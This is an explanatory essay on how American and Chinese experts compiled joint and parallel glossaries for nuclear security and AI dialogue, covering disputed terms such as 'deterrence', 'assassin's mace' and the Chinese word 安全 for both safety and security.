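# Joint English–Chinese glossaries from US–China technical dialogue: nuclear security and AI

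## Why American and Chinese experts write glossaries together

American and Chinese experts have met unofficially since 1988 to discuss nuclear weapons, and since 2019 to discuss artificial intelligence in national security. Both groups eventually defined their terms in writing. The nuclear experts published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 terms in 2008. The AI experts published a first pair of glossaries, one American and one Chinese, in 2024, and have added to them since.

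In the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (the nuclear glossary), the heads of its two working groups, Ming-Shih Lu and Tian Dongfeng, write that the experts kept running into "differing interpretations of terms" during almost 20 years of talks, even though they knew each other well and had bilingual colleagues at hand. The two sides could understand a sentence differently even when an interpreter had translated it correctly.

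Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) highlights one important difference, over what counts as a nuclear explosion. A ban on nuclear tests needs a clear definition, and the two teams wrote a long note to settle it. A pulsed reactor does not count, because the chain reaction stops when the fuel heats up and expands. A fusion device built to get energy from tiny fuel pellets does not count either.

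Part of the trouble is historical. According to Kulacki's essay *Chickens Talking With Ducks* (2011), American and Soviet specialists developed the vocabulary of nuclear arms control during their arms race, and Chinese specialists adopted it later to talk to foreigners. Kulacki, the China project manager at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that Americans and Russians can argue in this vocabulary for hours because they share the fear behind it, that the other side might destroy their missiles in a single first strike. China never had the forces to threaten the United States in that way, so its experts learned the words without having experienced the situation that produced them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a Washington think tank, likewise found US–China exchanges regular but "difficult and inefficient", and did not think different threats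 and arsenals fully explained why.

### Track II dialogue

Official talks between governments are called Track I. A Track II dialogue is a regular unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from rival states, who do not speak for their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and William Davidson, who headed an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs, coined the term "Track II" in 1981. Montville was working on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and wanted a way around the sterile routine of formal negotiation. When serving officials also attend in a private capacity, people often call the dialogue Track 1.5, though Wheeler (2014) points out in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* that no firm rule separates it from Track II.

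The press stays out of these meetings, and participants may not attribute what they hear to anyone by name, so a retired general or a weapons physicist can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. Much therefore depends on casual talk, where the language problem is worst. Most of the Americans do not speak Chinese. Nearly all the Chinese speak some English, but often not enough for a long discussion of nuclear strategy. Organizers pay for interpreters at the formal sessions but normally not at dinner. Wheeler, who wrote his survey for a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, thinks Americans learn about China's nuclear plans from such talks only slowly and modestly. He still wants the talks to continue, and lists "common lexicons" among their benefits.

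The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC) produced the nuclear glossary together. CISAC has held dialogues with Moscow since 1981, with China since 1988 and with India since 1999. CSGAC is part of the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, which was founded in 1985 and describes itself as China's largest non-governmental peace organization.

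Both sides of this "non-governmental" dialogue have ties to their governments. CSGAC's chairman, Hu Side, designed nuclear weapons and later ran the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which is responsible for China's warheads. According to Wheeler, every Chinese institution in the nuclear meetings has some tie to a national security organization, and Chinese participants have told Americans that they coordinate beforehand. On the American side, the Academy's congressional charter requires it to advise the federal government, and the Department of Energy paid for its work on the glossary. The participants are unofficial in the sense that their governments can disown them. That is probably the right position for writing a glossary, since they use the terms in their work and nobody can hold a state to what they write.

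Funding and meeting places can differ between dialogues. The Track II dialogue on AI and security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has met in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

### Between a treaty and a dictionary

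A definition in a treaty creates rights and duties. For example, the standard agreement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a country's nuclear materials excludes ore from "source material", a term that covers natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. A government that has signed the agreement can cite this exclusion when an inspector asks about a pile of uranium ore. Similarly, START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on cutting strategic weapons, provides for 13 types of "on-site inspection". The nuclear glossary includes both terms and correctly reports the exclusion of ore and the number of inspection types. If the two teams had copied either wrongly, they would have misinformed readers but changed no country's obligations.

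Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) warns that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative" and that official policy will supersede them.

Neither an ordinary dictionary nor an expert glossary binds anyone, but a dictionary's editors decide its entries alone. They collect examples of how people use a word and write up what they find, even if a foreign ministry dislikes the result. Experts writing a joint glossary need the agreement of the other side, which can refuse. This makes the work slow, but it is also most of the reason for doing it, because each side can learn something from the other's refusal that no dictionary would show. In their preface, Lu and Tian write that where the two sides cannot agree on a meaning, each should at least know how the other uses the term.

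A glossary can be joint or parallel. In a joint glossary, such as the nuclear one, the two sides write one text in both languages and both take responsibility for all of it. In parallel glossaries, the form Brookings and CISS chose, each side writes its own definitions for the same list of terms. A joint glossary gives the reader a common meaning wherever the two sides could find one. Parallel glossaries leave the reader to compare the definitions, but neither side has to endorse one it disagrees with.

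### How translation fails

For most of the 1,000 nuclear terms, the two teams paired the English with an undisputed Chinese equivalent, such as 轻水堆 (qīngshuǐduī) for "light water reactor." The rest were difficult in one of three ways.

Sometimes one word has several equivalents. The teams translate "nuclear warhead", the part of the weapon that destroys the target, as 核战斗部 (hé zhàndòubù), and add that Chinese writers on arms control often call it 核弹头 (hé dàntóu) instead. But 弹头 (dàntóu) can also mean "reentry vehicle", the body that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere, and the glossary uses it in that sense under "nuclear missile reentry vehicle". The Chinese for "spare warhead" also contains 弹头, though a spare warhead need not be on a missile. If a Chinese negotiator offers to count 弹头, an American can't tell from the word alone whether he means warheads or reentry vehicles.

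A term can have an exact translation and still mean different things to each side. "Strategic defense" translates literally as 战略防御 (zhànlüè fángyù), but the glossary gives it two definitions. In Chinese thinking about a long war, it is the stage in which an army holds off a stronger attacker, saves its own strength, wears the enemy down and prepares to go on the offensive. Americans use it to mean the ability to defeat an enemy's long-range nuclear weapons, and the next entry is Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, the plan for missile defenses in space. If an American proposed talks on strategic defense, meaning interceptors, a Chinese counterpart could reasonably think he meant a phase of a land war and be puzzled by the proposal.

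"Deterrence" is a more dangerous case, because Chinese specialists themselves use different words for it. The glossary has 威慑 (wēishè), the usual word among Chinese experts who meet foreigners. Kulacki read a classified textbook for officers of the Second Artillery, the force that then operated China's land-based nuclear missiles, and found that it uses wēishè for coercion and 遏制 (èzhì) for deterrence. The glossary's Chinese text is not wholly consistent either, using 遏制 for "containment" in one entry and for "deterring" in the definition of China's own nuclear strategy. Kulacki warns that someone who reads the textbook in English sees only the word the translator picked. He thinks this has helped persuade some Americans that China is hiding a second, more aggressive nuclear policy from them, when two groups of Chinese specialists had built their vocabularies without consulting each other.

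Some terms are easy to translate but refer to something that only one country has. "Self-defensive nuclear strategy" (自卫防御核战略) is China's official name for its own policy, including the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The "new strategic triad" comes from the Pentagon's 2002 Nuclear Posture Review and means strike forces, defenses and the industry behind them. It is easy to confuse with the old triad of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. The glossary could only label such terms as Chinese or American. Sometimes it is unclear which country a term belongs to. American strategists use "assassin's mace" (杀手锏, shāshǒujiǎn) for a Chinese plan to beat a stronger enemy with one sudden technological blow. According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms*, the Chinese team at first dismissed the term as US jargon, but accepted it after learning that former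 president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech.

### One word for safety and security: 安全

English speakers distinguish safety from security, though not always carefully. Safety concerns accidents, and security concerns deliberate harm. Chinese speakers normally use 安全 (ānquán) for both, and the nuclear glossary shows how much confusion this can cause.

Its English title promises a "Nuclear Security Glossary". The Chinese title is 汉英/英汉核安全术语, where 核安全 (hé ānquán) stands for "nuclear security". But 核安全 is also the normal Chinese for nuclear safety, and inside the book the compilers use it in exactly that sense, for the treaty on preventing accidents at nuclear power plants. These are some of the terms they had to deal with:

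| English in the glossary | Chinese in the glossary | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Glossary (the title) | 核安全术语 | weapons, arms control, inspections |
| Nuclear Safety Convention | 核安全公约 | accidents at power plants |
| nuclear weapon safety | 核武器安全性 | accidents with weapons |
| nuclear weapon security | 核武器保安性 | unauthorized use of weapons |
| national security strategy | 国家安全战略 | protecting the state |

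Only one row doesn't use 安全. To distinguish the security of weapons from the term in the row above, the compilers chose 保安 (bǎo'ān), the everyday Chinese word for a security guard. Chinese can therefore mark the difference, though people usually don't.

The Chinese cataloguers filed the book under 核工程-安全技术 ("nuclear engineering: safety technology"), apparently taking the title in its engineering sense. None of its eight parts is about safety engineering. They cover subjects from arms control and nuclear strategy through test bans and verification to basic nuclear science.

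The same word causes the same trouble with AI, where more is at stake because "AI safety" and "AI security" are the names of two fields in English. AI safety is mostly about the harm a system might do through its own faults or misdirected goals, while AI security is mostly about attackers who might steal a model, hack it or use it for crime. The Chinese for both is 人工智能安全 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán), so translators of Chinese policy documents have to choose between them, often several times on a page. TC260, a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The English version has "safety" in the title and "security" twice in the first principle, where the Chinese has 安全 each time. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body, and a second version of the framework came out in September 2025.

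Translating 安全 as "safety" throughout does not solve the problem. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, did so when it translated a Chinese standard for generative AI, and counted more than 30 "safety risks" in it. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere. Others concern how a chatbot answers questions about China's political system and history. Very few Americans would call those AI safety risks, but the label is natural in Chinese because 安全 also covers political stability.

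This matters for a current dispute about whether the two countries worry about the same things. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that 人工智能安全, a loosely defined term in Chinese policy documents, has begun to include international concerns, especially the risk that AI could threaten human survival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites both and urges caution. As an example of "imagined convergence", it gives a pledge on 人工智能安全 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in Chinese and English.

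安全 is so broad that Chinese officials could add human extinction to their list of worries without changing their vocabulary, and Sheehan may well be right that they have started to. For the same reason, an American can find his own worries in a Chinese text whose writers were thinking of censorship. The only way to tell is to ask the writers what they meant the word to include. In May 2026, as the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, asked for something close to that. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she thought a sweeping deal unrealistic and put "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" on a short list of narrower steps.

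### The glossaries

- 2008: the nuclear glossary, a joint glossary of about 1,000 terms by CISAC and CSGAC.
- 2015: the Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms, or P5 glossary, an official text by the governments of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the National Academies trace back to the 2008 project.
- 2024: the first parallel AI glossaries, with the American half dated 30 August and the Chinese half titled Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).
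- 2025: nine terms for AI risks, which each side defined for itself, published by Brookings on 15 March and in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) on 22 March.
- 2026: one more term in the American AI glossary, on 20 January.

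## How the nuclear security glossary was compiled

CISAC and CSGAC needed about a year and a half to agree on the nuclear glossary and another year to bring it out.

In April 2006 the two committees discussed whether they could write an unclassified glossary together and decided it was worth doing. Each formed a working group, the groups agreed on a framework, and CSGAC drew up a first list of terms. The experts then worked mainly by e-mail. They met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007, went through several more rounds of e-mail, and sent the draft to reviewers in both countries. At a last joint meeting in November 2007 they settled the terms, definitions and references. Lu and Tian give this account in the preface to the National Academies' glossary.

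CSGAC wrote the first list, so the Americans began by responding to Chinese choices. Some entries, such as "hegemonism", "comprehensive national power" and the "Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence", are set phrases of Chinese foreign policy and probably came from that list. The Americans could also propose terms, and "nuclear football", the nickname for the briefcase a US president would use to order a nuclear strike, was almost certainly one of theirs. Either side could object to a term, as the Chinese did for a while with "assassin's mace".

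Lu and Tian dated their preface April 2008. The Atomic Energy Press in Beijing gave the same date for its first printing of 2,000 copies, priced at 128 yuan each. According to Physics Today, the National Academies unveiled the book on 20 November 2008. The magazine's January 2009 report attributes two months of the delay to the earthquake that struck Sichuan in May. This is plausible because the Chinese printer was in Mianyang, a Sichuan city that is also home to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, but it leaves several months unexplained.

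The National Academies' web page on the project gives a different timetable, in which the work starts around June 2007 and lasts 18 months, with two joint meetings and a third in the United States to finish the text. The glossary came out on time by that schedule, but the experts had already met twice in Beijing by June 2007. The page probably describes the formal American project, with its appointed committee and review procedure, which began after the work was under way.

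### Fifteen authors and sixteen reviewers

Five Americans and ten Chinese wrote the glossary. Lu, a scientist who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the American group. The other American scientists were Richard Garwin, who worked out the design of the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 and then spent his career at IBM; Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist at Berkeley; and Alvin Trivelpiece, who had retired from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The fifth American was Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies Chinese strategy.

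Tian, the Chinese chairman, came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, as did Hu Side and one other member. Another five worked at the Beijing Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which does much of the theoretical work on Chinese weapons. The remaining two of the ten worked for CSGAC.

Lu and Tian single out Garwin and Hu Side for guiding the project through all its phases. Both men had designed nuclear weapons. Weapons physicists from rival countries learn the same physics, so they can agree quickly on what a neutron generator does, but they have no special authority on what their governments mean by "deterrence".

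The reviewers partly made up for this, at least on the American side. The National Academies list six American reviewers, most of them specialists in Chinese security policy or nuclear strategy. They included James Mulvenon, who ran a research center at a defense contractor, Brad Roberts of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, and Christopher Twomey of the Naval Postgraduate School. The ten Chinese reviewers were closer in background to the Chinese authors. Several came from the weapons laboratories and the state nuclear company, and others from the People's Liberation Army's armaments department, the defense ministry and a Beijing institute for international relations.

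The two reviews worked differently. In the United States, the Academies appointed an outsider, R. Stephen Berry of the University of Chicago, to make sure the authors considered every comment. In China, the reviewers elected one of their members, Qian Shaojun, to lead them through the terms, and they gave most of their attention to the ones with definitions. The Chinese panel also included the secretary-general of CSGAC's parent association and an editor from the publishing house, who both had some interest in seeing the book published. Neither country's reviewers saw the final draft or were asked to endorse it, and the authors and their institutions remained responsible for it.

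Government officials also had a say, though less formally. The authors thank unnamed "well-informed officials" in both countries, whose views they call essential to the glossary. Officials could influence definitions this way without committing their governments to them, which suited a project of unofficial experts.

The American funding came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Americans wrote the book with designers of Chinese nuclear weapons. It carries the usual notice that its opinions are the authors' own, and it lists no Chinese sponsor.

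The two sides share the copyright in all languages and media, and the agreement's wording seems to let either of them authorize publication. Each side had its own publisher. The Atomic Energy Press, which belongs to the state nuclear company, printed the Chinese edition. The National Academies Press also offers the book as a free download.

### Borrowed definitions

The authors took definitions from existing texts where they could and wrote few from scratch. According to Lu and Tian, they looked first in international documents, then in official government documents, and then in works of some standing. Lu and Tian's examples of such works include publications of the National Academy of Sciences, the Chinese *Arms Control and Disarmament Handbook*, and the nuclear energy volume of a Chinese dictionary of defense technology. The authors could also use the work that two American organizations,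 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Monterey Institute, had done in 2002 on a dictionary of nuclear terms.

Every defined term has at least one source, often with a page or paragraph number. The compilers marked a definition "From" if they kept the source's wording and "Modified from" if they changed it. For example, the US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms described a campaign as a series of related military operations with a common objective. To define "nuclear campaign", the compilers added the words "using nuclear weapons", which gave them a definition that neither side needed to argue about.

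The marks show how much the compilers borrowed. In the first half of the English section, from "absorbed dose" to "nuclear explosion", 77 terms have a definition. The compilers kept the source's wording in 40 of these entries, changed it in 34, and did some of each in three. Thirteen of the 77 entries draw on the IAEA's own glossary of inspection terms, and all 13 are marked "From". The compilers used the Pentagon's dictionary in eight entries and adapted its wording in five of them. This fits their order of preference, since both countries belong to the IAEA, while the Pentagon is the US defense ministry.

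Borrowing a definition is easier than negotiating one. When two teams draft a definition together, each new wording comes from one team, and the other has to accept or reject it. Neither team gives way by accepting a sentence from the IAEA, because neither wrote it. Inspectors and government lawyers have also used the IAEA's wording for years, so most of its faults have been found.

Secrecy was probably another reason to quote published definitions. The authors had agreed to keep the glossary unclassified, but most of them knew a great deal of classified information. A Chinese weapons designer who writes his own definition of a "canned subassembly" (the second stage of a hydrogen bomb, in its container) has to consider whether each phrase gives something away. Quoting a published American book avoids that risk. An author whose government dislikes a definition can also point to the source.

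The group also had around 1,000 terms to get through and held only three joint meetings, which probably left too little time to debate every definition at the meetings.

However, the two sides may sometimes have agreed only that the source of a borrowed definition was respectable, while readers of a joint glossary will naturally take a single definition as a view that both sides hold. The joint definition of "deterrence", for example, is the Pentagon's, word for word.

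The mark "From" is also less exact than it looks. It appears in both the English and Chinese columns, but one of the two is always a translation, so it cannot be identical to the source and sometimes differs from it in meaning.

The compilers took the entry on "fissionable material" from the IAEA. It gives two examples of substances that fast neutrons can split but slow ones cannot. The English column lists uranium-236 and plutonium-240, while the Chinese column has uranium-238 in place of uranium-236. The English is probably a misprint, since uranium-238 is the usual example, but the statement is true of both uranium isotopes.

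The entry on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence has a larger discrepancy between the English and Chinese texts. These principles are rules for relations between states, such as non-interference in each other's affairs. Zhou Enlai put them forward in talks with India, and the two countries' prime ministers included them in a joint communiqué in 1954. The English text ends with their adoption in many other international documents. The Chinese sentence adds that they have become recognized norms for guiding international relations, a political claim that Beijing often makes. Perhaps the Americans would not endorse that claim in English, or perhaps a translator dropped half a sentence. Either way, Chinese and American readers come away with different ideas of what the other side accepted.

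### From simple pairs to several meanings

Most terms in the glossary have no definition. One side proposed a term, the other agreed on the translation, and the compilers printed the pair. Lu and Tian call this "just a matter of translation", which is clearly true of terms like "half-life" (半衰期, bànshuāiqī) and "arms control" (军备控制, jūnbèi kòngzhì).

The American plan was to define about 100 of 1,000 terms, but the glossary ended up with more definitions. In the first half of the English section, 77 of the 466 terms are defined, or about one in six. If the second half is similar, the whole book has around 165 definitions.

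The definitions are unevenly spread across subjects. In the glossary's subject index, which lists the terms under each heading alphabetically, 19 of the first 25 terms under "nuclear strategy" have a definition, while none of the first 26 under "basis of nuclear science" has one. Physicists everywhere mean the same thing by "isotope", so a Chinese scientist needs only to know the English word. Strategic terms come from the plans and fears of particular governments, so the 15 people working on the glossary had to explain what they meant by "hedging strategy".

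Some of the undefined terms are still surprising. "No-first-use of nuclear weapons" is the center of China's declared nuclear policy, but its entry gives only the English phrase and its Chinese equivalent. "Fissile material" has no definition either, although one of the glossary's eight parts is about a ban on producing it. The entry for "fissionable material", a few lines further down, explains which substances count as fissile.

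Lu and Tian write that a term needed a definition when it had a single meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other that referred to quite different things. In those cases the authors worked out one common definition and printed it in both languages. "Countervalue strike" shows why definitions were needed. American strategists coined "countervalue" for attacks on things an enemy values, a meaning an ordinary English speaker could not guess. The Chinese equivalent, 打击社会财富 (dǎjī shèhuì cáifù), literally means a strike against the wealth of society, which suggests factories and banks. Someone who knew only the Chinese phrase might not realize that it covers killing a city's inhabitants. The definition makes clear that the targets include "population and industry centers".

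Two other entries distinguish things with confusingly similar names. In a "hydrodynamic experiment", engineers use ordinary explosives to crush a mock-up of a bomb in which uranium-238, tungsten or steel replaces the nuclear explosive. The name comes from the way the materials flow like liquids under the pressure. The experiment releases no nuclear energy and does not require a test site.

A "hydronuclear experiment" uses real bomb material, and a chain reaction may barely begin. Scientists at Los Alamos first did such experiments between 1958 and 1961, when the United States had suspended nuclear testing. They wanted to know whether a weapon would stay safe if its explosive accidentally went off at a single point. According to the definition, some of these experiments released nuclear energy, but less than a design limit of 7 megajoules, about the energy of 1.7 kilograms of TNT.

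Anyone negotiating a test ban has to know whether the other side is talking about hydrodynamic experiments (流体动力学实验) or hydronuclear experiments (流体核实验). Only hydronuclear experiments can release nuclear energy, and the two terms are nearly as similar in Chinese as they are in English.

One definition contains a formula. "Equivalent megatonnage" sounds like a plain measure of explosive power, but the compilers define it as

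EMT = (Y/Y₀)^(2/3)

where Y is the power of the warhead and Y₀ is one megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. The reason for the exponent is that the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the power of the bomb. A one-megaton warhead has an equivalent megatonnage of 1. A warhead with a tenth of that power has about 0.22, so ten of them together have about 2.2, although they contain the same total explosive power as the single large one. Two negotiators who both said "megatons", one of them meaning raw power and the other meaning this, could disagree by a factor of two about the same arsenal.

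Other terms have more than one meaning even within one language. For these, the compilers often agreed on one translation and then listed the meanings a reader might come across, for instance in military or diplomatic circles. "National technical means" refers to the satellites, listening posts and other equipment with which a country watches other countries from outside their territory, and it has two definitions. Under the first, the equipment belongs to one country, which uses the information on its own, often to gather intelligence. Under the second, the equipment is used to check whether another party keeps to an agreement, and a government may use the findings to challenge that party under an international verification system.

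Both definitions cover the same equipment but differ over what the owner may do with the pictures. An accused country can refuse to discuss a satellite photograph if it is private intelligence, but will find that harder if it is a recognized tool of verification. The glossary gives both definitions with their sources, which avoided the need to choose between them and warned each side that the other might have a different one in mind.

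The two definitions of "new thinking" are much closer in meaning. According to Physics Today, the phrase still refers in Chinese policy language to the ideas of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Both definitions describe those ideas and include the principle that the interests of humanity come before those of a class. The first definition puts more weight on sovereignty and on each people's right to choose its own way of life. The second covers more military policy, including the view that the Soviet Union could be safe without matching American forces. The English and Chinese columns differ here too. In the first definition, the English describes nuclear war as a threat to human life, while the Chinese refers to war of any kind.

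These two definitions do not seem to prevent any misunderstanding. The teams may simply have each brought a good source and seen no reason to drop either. But discussing the definitions may have taught the teams something that the printed entry does not show. Jeanloz told Physics Today that the process was "enormously useful" and that the Chinese had given the Americans a better understanding of the ambiguities in a translation and their implications.

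### Four definitions of "nuclear weapon"

Translating "nuclear weapon" as 核武器 (héwǔqì) was easy, and the compilers use the pair as a sample entry in their introduction. But the term ended up with four definitions. Physics Today reports that NATO uses one of them and the Russian government uses another.

The people who had built nuclear weapons had little difficulty with the physics, and they agreed on a definition and a long note for "nuclear explosion". "Nuclear weapon" was harder to define because some definitions include more parts than others. The glossary has separate entries for the pit (the core of an atomic bomb), the physics package, the canned subassembly, the warhead, the reentry vehicle and the missile.

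NATO's standard definition of "nuclear weapon" covers a complete assembly, in its final form, that can produce the intended nuclear reaction once armed and fired. Russian military writers often use the term more broadly, for the warhead together with its delivery missile or aircraft and its control equipment. A dismantled bomb is therefore not a nuclear weapon under NATO's definition, while a missile without a warhead can still count as part of one in the broader usage. Governments that promise to cut their "nuclear weapons" by a third could be promising to remove different objects.

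The compilers' order of preference for sources could not settle how to define "nuclear weapon". The first place to look would have been the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main international agreement on the subject, but it does not define the term, only which countries count as nuclear weapon states. That left the definitions of particular governments and alliances, and the Chinese and American teams had no reason to prefer one of them.

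The glossary gives four definitions of "nuclear weapon", including NATO's and Russia's. The compilers could have written their own definition, which would probably have been clear and correct but of limited use, since no government or alliance would have been using it. With the four definitions, a Chinese specialist reading a NATO document can look up what NATO means by the term, and an American can do the same with a Russian document. Neither NATO nor Russia took part in the glossary, so the compilers must have been thinking of talks beyond their own. Four definitions are inconvenient for a reader who only wants to know what a nuclear weapon is, but they are more useful than one to a negotiator, because he learns that he has to ask what the other side means.

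Both sides thought other terms built on the same words were clear enough without explanation. One was "second-generation nuclear weapon", which designers use to mean a hydrogen bomb. Another was "theory of low intensity conflict", which is more surprising because strategists have argued for decades about where low intensity stops.

### Using the book

Readers can look up a term in either language. The English section is in alphabetical order, and the Chinese section follows pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Where several Chinese terms begin with the same sound, the order depends on the tone and then on the number of strokes in the character. The compilers print pinyin beside every Chinese term, though not beside the definitions, so an American who cannot read Chinese characters can try to say the word without an interpreter.

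Both sections also have an index by subject, in eight parts:

| Part | What it covers | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arms control and disarmament | international security, law, negotiating bodies, treaties | détente, Conference on Disarmament, START I |
| 2. Nuclear arms | strategy, weapons, missiles | launch-on-warning, hydrogen bomb, silo |
| 3. Nuclear test ban | treaties, testing and monitoring | underground nuclear test, radioactive fallout |
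| 4. Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | IAEA inspections, materials, factories, record-keeping | plutonium, gas centrifuge, material unaccounted for |
| 5. Non-proliferation | export controls, nuclear-free zones | trigger list, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| 6. Confidence-building measures | agreements and organizations that reduce tension | Open Skies Treaty, defense white paper |
| 7. Verification of treaties | inspections, satellites, seals | on-site inspection, seismic monitoring |
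| 8. Basis of nuclear science | atoms and radiation | half-life, neutrons |

The parts differ greatly in size, and the differences fit the authors' backgrounds. Part 4 takes up about seven of the index's 19 pages, with long lists of centrifuge components and chemical processes, although no treaty banning the production of fissile material existed in 2008. The part on confidence-building, which is mostly about politics, has just 13 terms. One is "continental shelf", presumably included because of disputes over the seabed.

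This arrangement lets an interpreter preparing for a test-ban session learn the terms in Part 3 and skip those on centrifuges. It also shows which subjects American and Chinese experts thought they would need to discuss. More than half of the index is in Parts 3, 4 and 7, which cover testing, materials and inspection, where an agreement depends on technical detail.

The authors did not expect the printed book to stay current. They put the same material online in a more convenient format, on two websites, one run by the Academies and the other by CSGAC's parent association, and planned to update it regularly. Readers would be able to see the original version alongside every change. Showing changes matters more for a joint glossary than for most reference books, because if one side could quietly alter a definition, the other would have to keep checking a text for which it shares responsibility.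 Lu and Tian also thought an expanded edition of the book might follow.

They promised a formal review of the list about a year after publication, with additions and corrections where necessary. The Academies' plan also included a study of the glossary's effect and more discussions between the two sides about how each was using the main terms in its current policy. These discussions could reveal changes in meaning that corrections to the list would not show, because a government can keep a term while changing the policy behind it.

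The authors invited comments from readers and printed an e-mail address for each team. The Chinese address ends in ".cm", the internet code for Cameroon, instead of ".cn", so comments sent to it may not have arrived. The Academies later reviewed the glossary's impact and added a small number of terms.

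## Disputed terms and deliberate ambiguity in the nuclear glossary

### "Assassin's mace"

Physics Today ranked "assassin's mace" (杀手锏, shāshǒujiǎn) among the most difficult of the glossary's 1,000 or so terms. A shāshǒu is a killer and a jiǎn is a metal rod used as a weapon, but in modern Chinese the phrase usually means a trump card, and can describe one held by a football coach.

American specialists on the Chinese military gave the phrase its more alarming meaning, a sudden technological blow against a stronger enemy. They were thinking mainly of Taiwan, where China might try to cripple American forces at the start if the United States sent them to defend the island.

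Lu told the magazine that the Chinese side at first dismissed the term as American jargon. The objection was fair, because the term used Chinese words to describe an American interpretation of China's plans. If a joint glossary listed it under nuclear strategy, readers could take the entry as China's admission that the plan existed.

The Chinese team changed its mind because of a Jiang Zemin speech, which showed that the phrase was not purely American. But Jiang could have meant any decisive advantage, as Chinese speakers normally do, rather than a surprise attack on American forces. The two sides agreed to include the term in the glossary but did not settle its meaning.

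The glossary defines "assassin's mace" (杀手锏) as a metal weapon that fighters in classical Chinese novels throw unexpectedly at an opponent in order to win, and explains the metaphor as "an adept ability or unique skill used at a critical moment." The definition doesn't mention Taiwan, technology or a stronger enemy. The glossary still indexes the term under nuclear strategy, next to "active defense" and "asymmetric warfare", so readers have to guess why it belongs there.

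The teams noted American meanings in other entries. The entry for "dissuasion" begins "In current U.S. thinking", and one of the notes on "active defense" begins "In the U.S." A similar note under "assassin's mace" would have taken two lines. The teams must have discussed the American meaning, since it caused the dispute, so they almost certainly left it out on purpose.

The compilers seem to have extended the same courtesy to the Americans. The glossary defines a "hedging strategy" as a balanced approach that fosters cooperation with a nation where possible "while also preparing for hostile activity." The definition names no nation and leaves out the use of the word that mattered most to the participants. The White House's 2006 national security strategy had promised to encourage Beijing to make the right choices while hedging against other possibilities. The Chinese equivalent, 两面下注 (liǎngmiàn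 xiàzhù), means placing bets on both sides, which is less flattering than "balanced".

### Deterrence and compellence

The glossary translates "deterrence" as 威慑 (wēishè), which combines a character for power or menace with one for frightening someone into submission. Neither character indicates whether the threat is meant to prevent an action or force one, a distinction American strategists care a great deal about. They use "deterrence" for a threat that keeps an opponent from acting and "compellence," a word the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, for one that makes the opponent act. Keeping American troops in South Korea to discourage an invasion is deterrence, while blockading an island until a government removes its missiles is compellence.

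Chinese writers can use 威慑 to mean either deterrence or coercion, and the textbook Kulacki read, written for officers of China's missile force, uses it for coercion. The difference affects how official statements sound. For years China urged the other nuclear powers to abandon nuclear deterrence based on first use, while keeping its own weapons for retaliation. This may seem hypocritical to an American who thinks of deterrence as the mildest use of nuclear weapons, but it is much more consistent if 威慑 suggests bullying. Li Bin, a physicist who became a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University, has argued along these lines that China built its nuclear weapons to resist coercion by others.

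In the National Academies volume, the two teams agreed on a single definition of "deterrence", the Pentagon's, which describes it as the prevention of an action by fear of the consequences and as "a state of mind." They then referred the reader to "compellence", which they defined as using the threat of force to make an adversary do what one wants. They translated it as 威逼 (wēibī), which replaces the character for frightening in the Chinese word for deterrence with one for forcing. According to a note, compellence is meant to stop an action already under way, while deterrence is meant to prevent a future one.

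The definition and the note are slightly inconsistent. If one government threatens another to make it hand over an island, that is compellence under the definition. Under the note, it is neither compellence nor deterrence, because there is no action under way to stop. The definition and the note come from different sources, which probably explains the inconsistency. Chinese readers still learn that 威慑 in this glossary does not include forcing someone to do something, and American readers learn the Chinese word that does.

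The entry after "deterrence", "deterrence of diversion", uses a different Chinese word for "deterrence", 遏制 (èzhì), which is the missile force textbook's word for nuclear deterrence. Diversion means secretly moving nuclear material out of inspected, peaceful uses, and inspectors deter it by making detection likely. The choice is sensible, because inspectors don't threaten force. But an officer trained on that textbook would see his word for coercion used for "deterrence", and his word for nuclear deterrence used for discouraging diversion.

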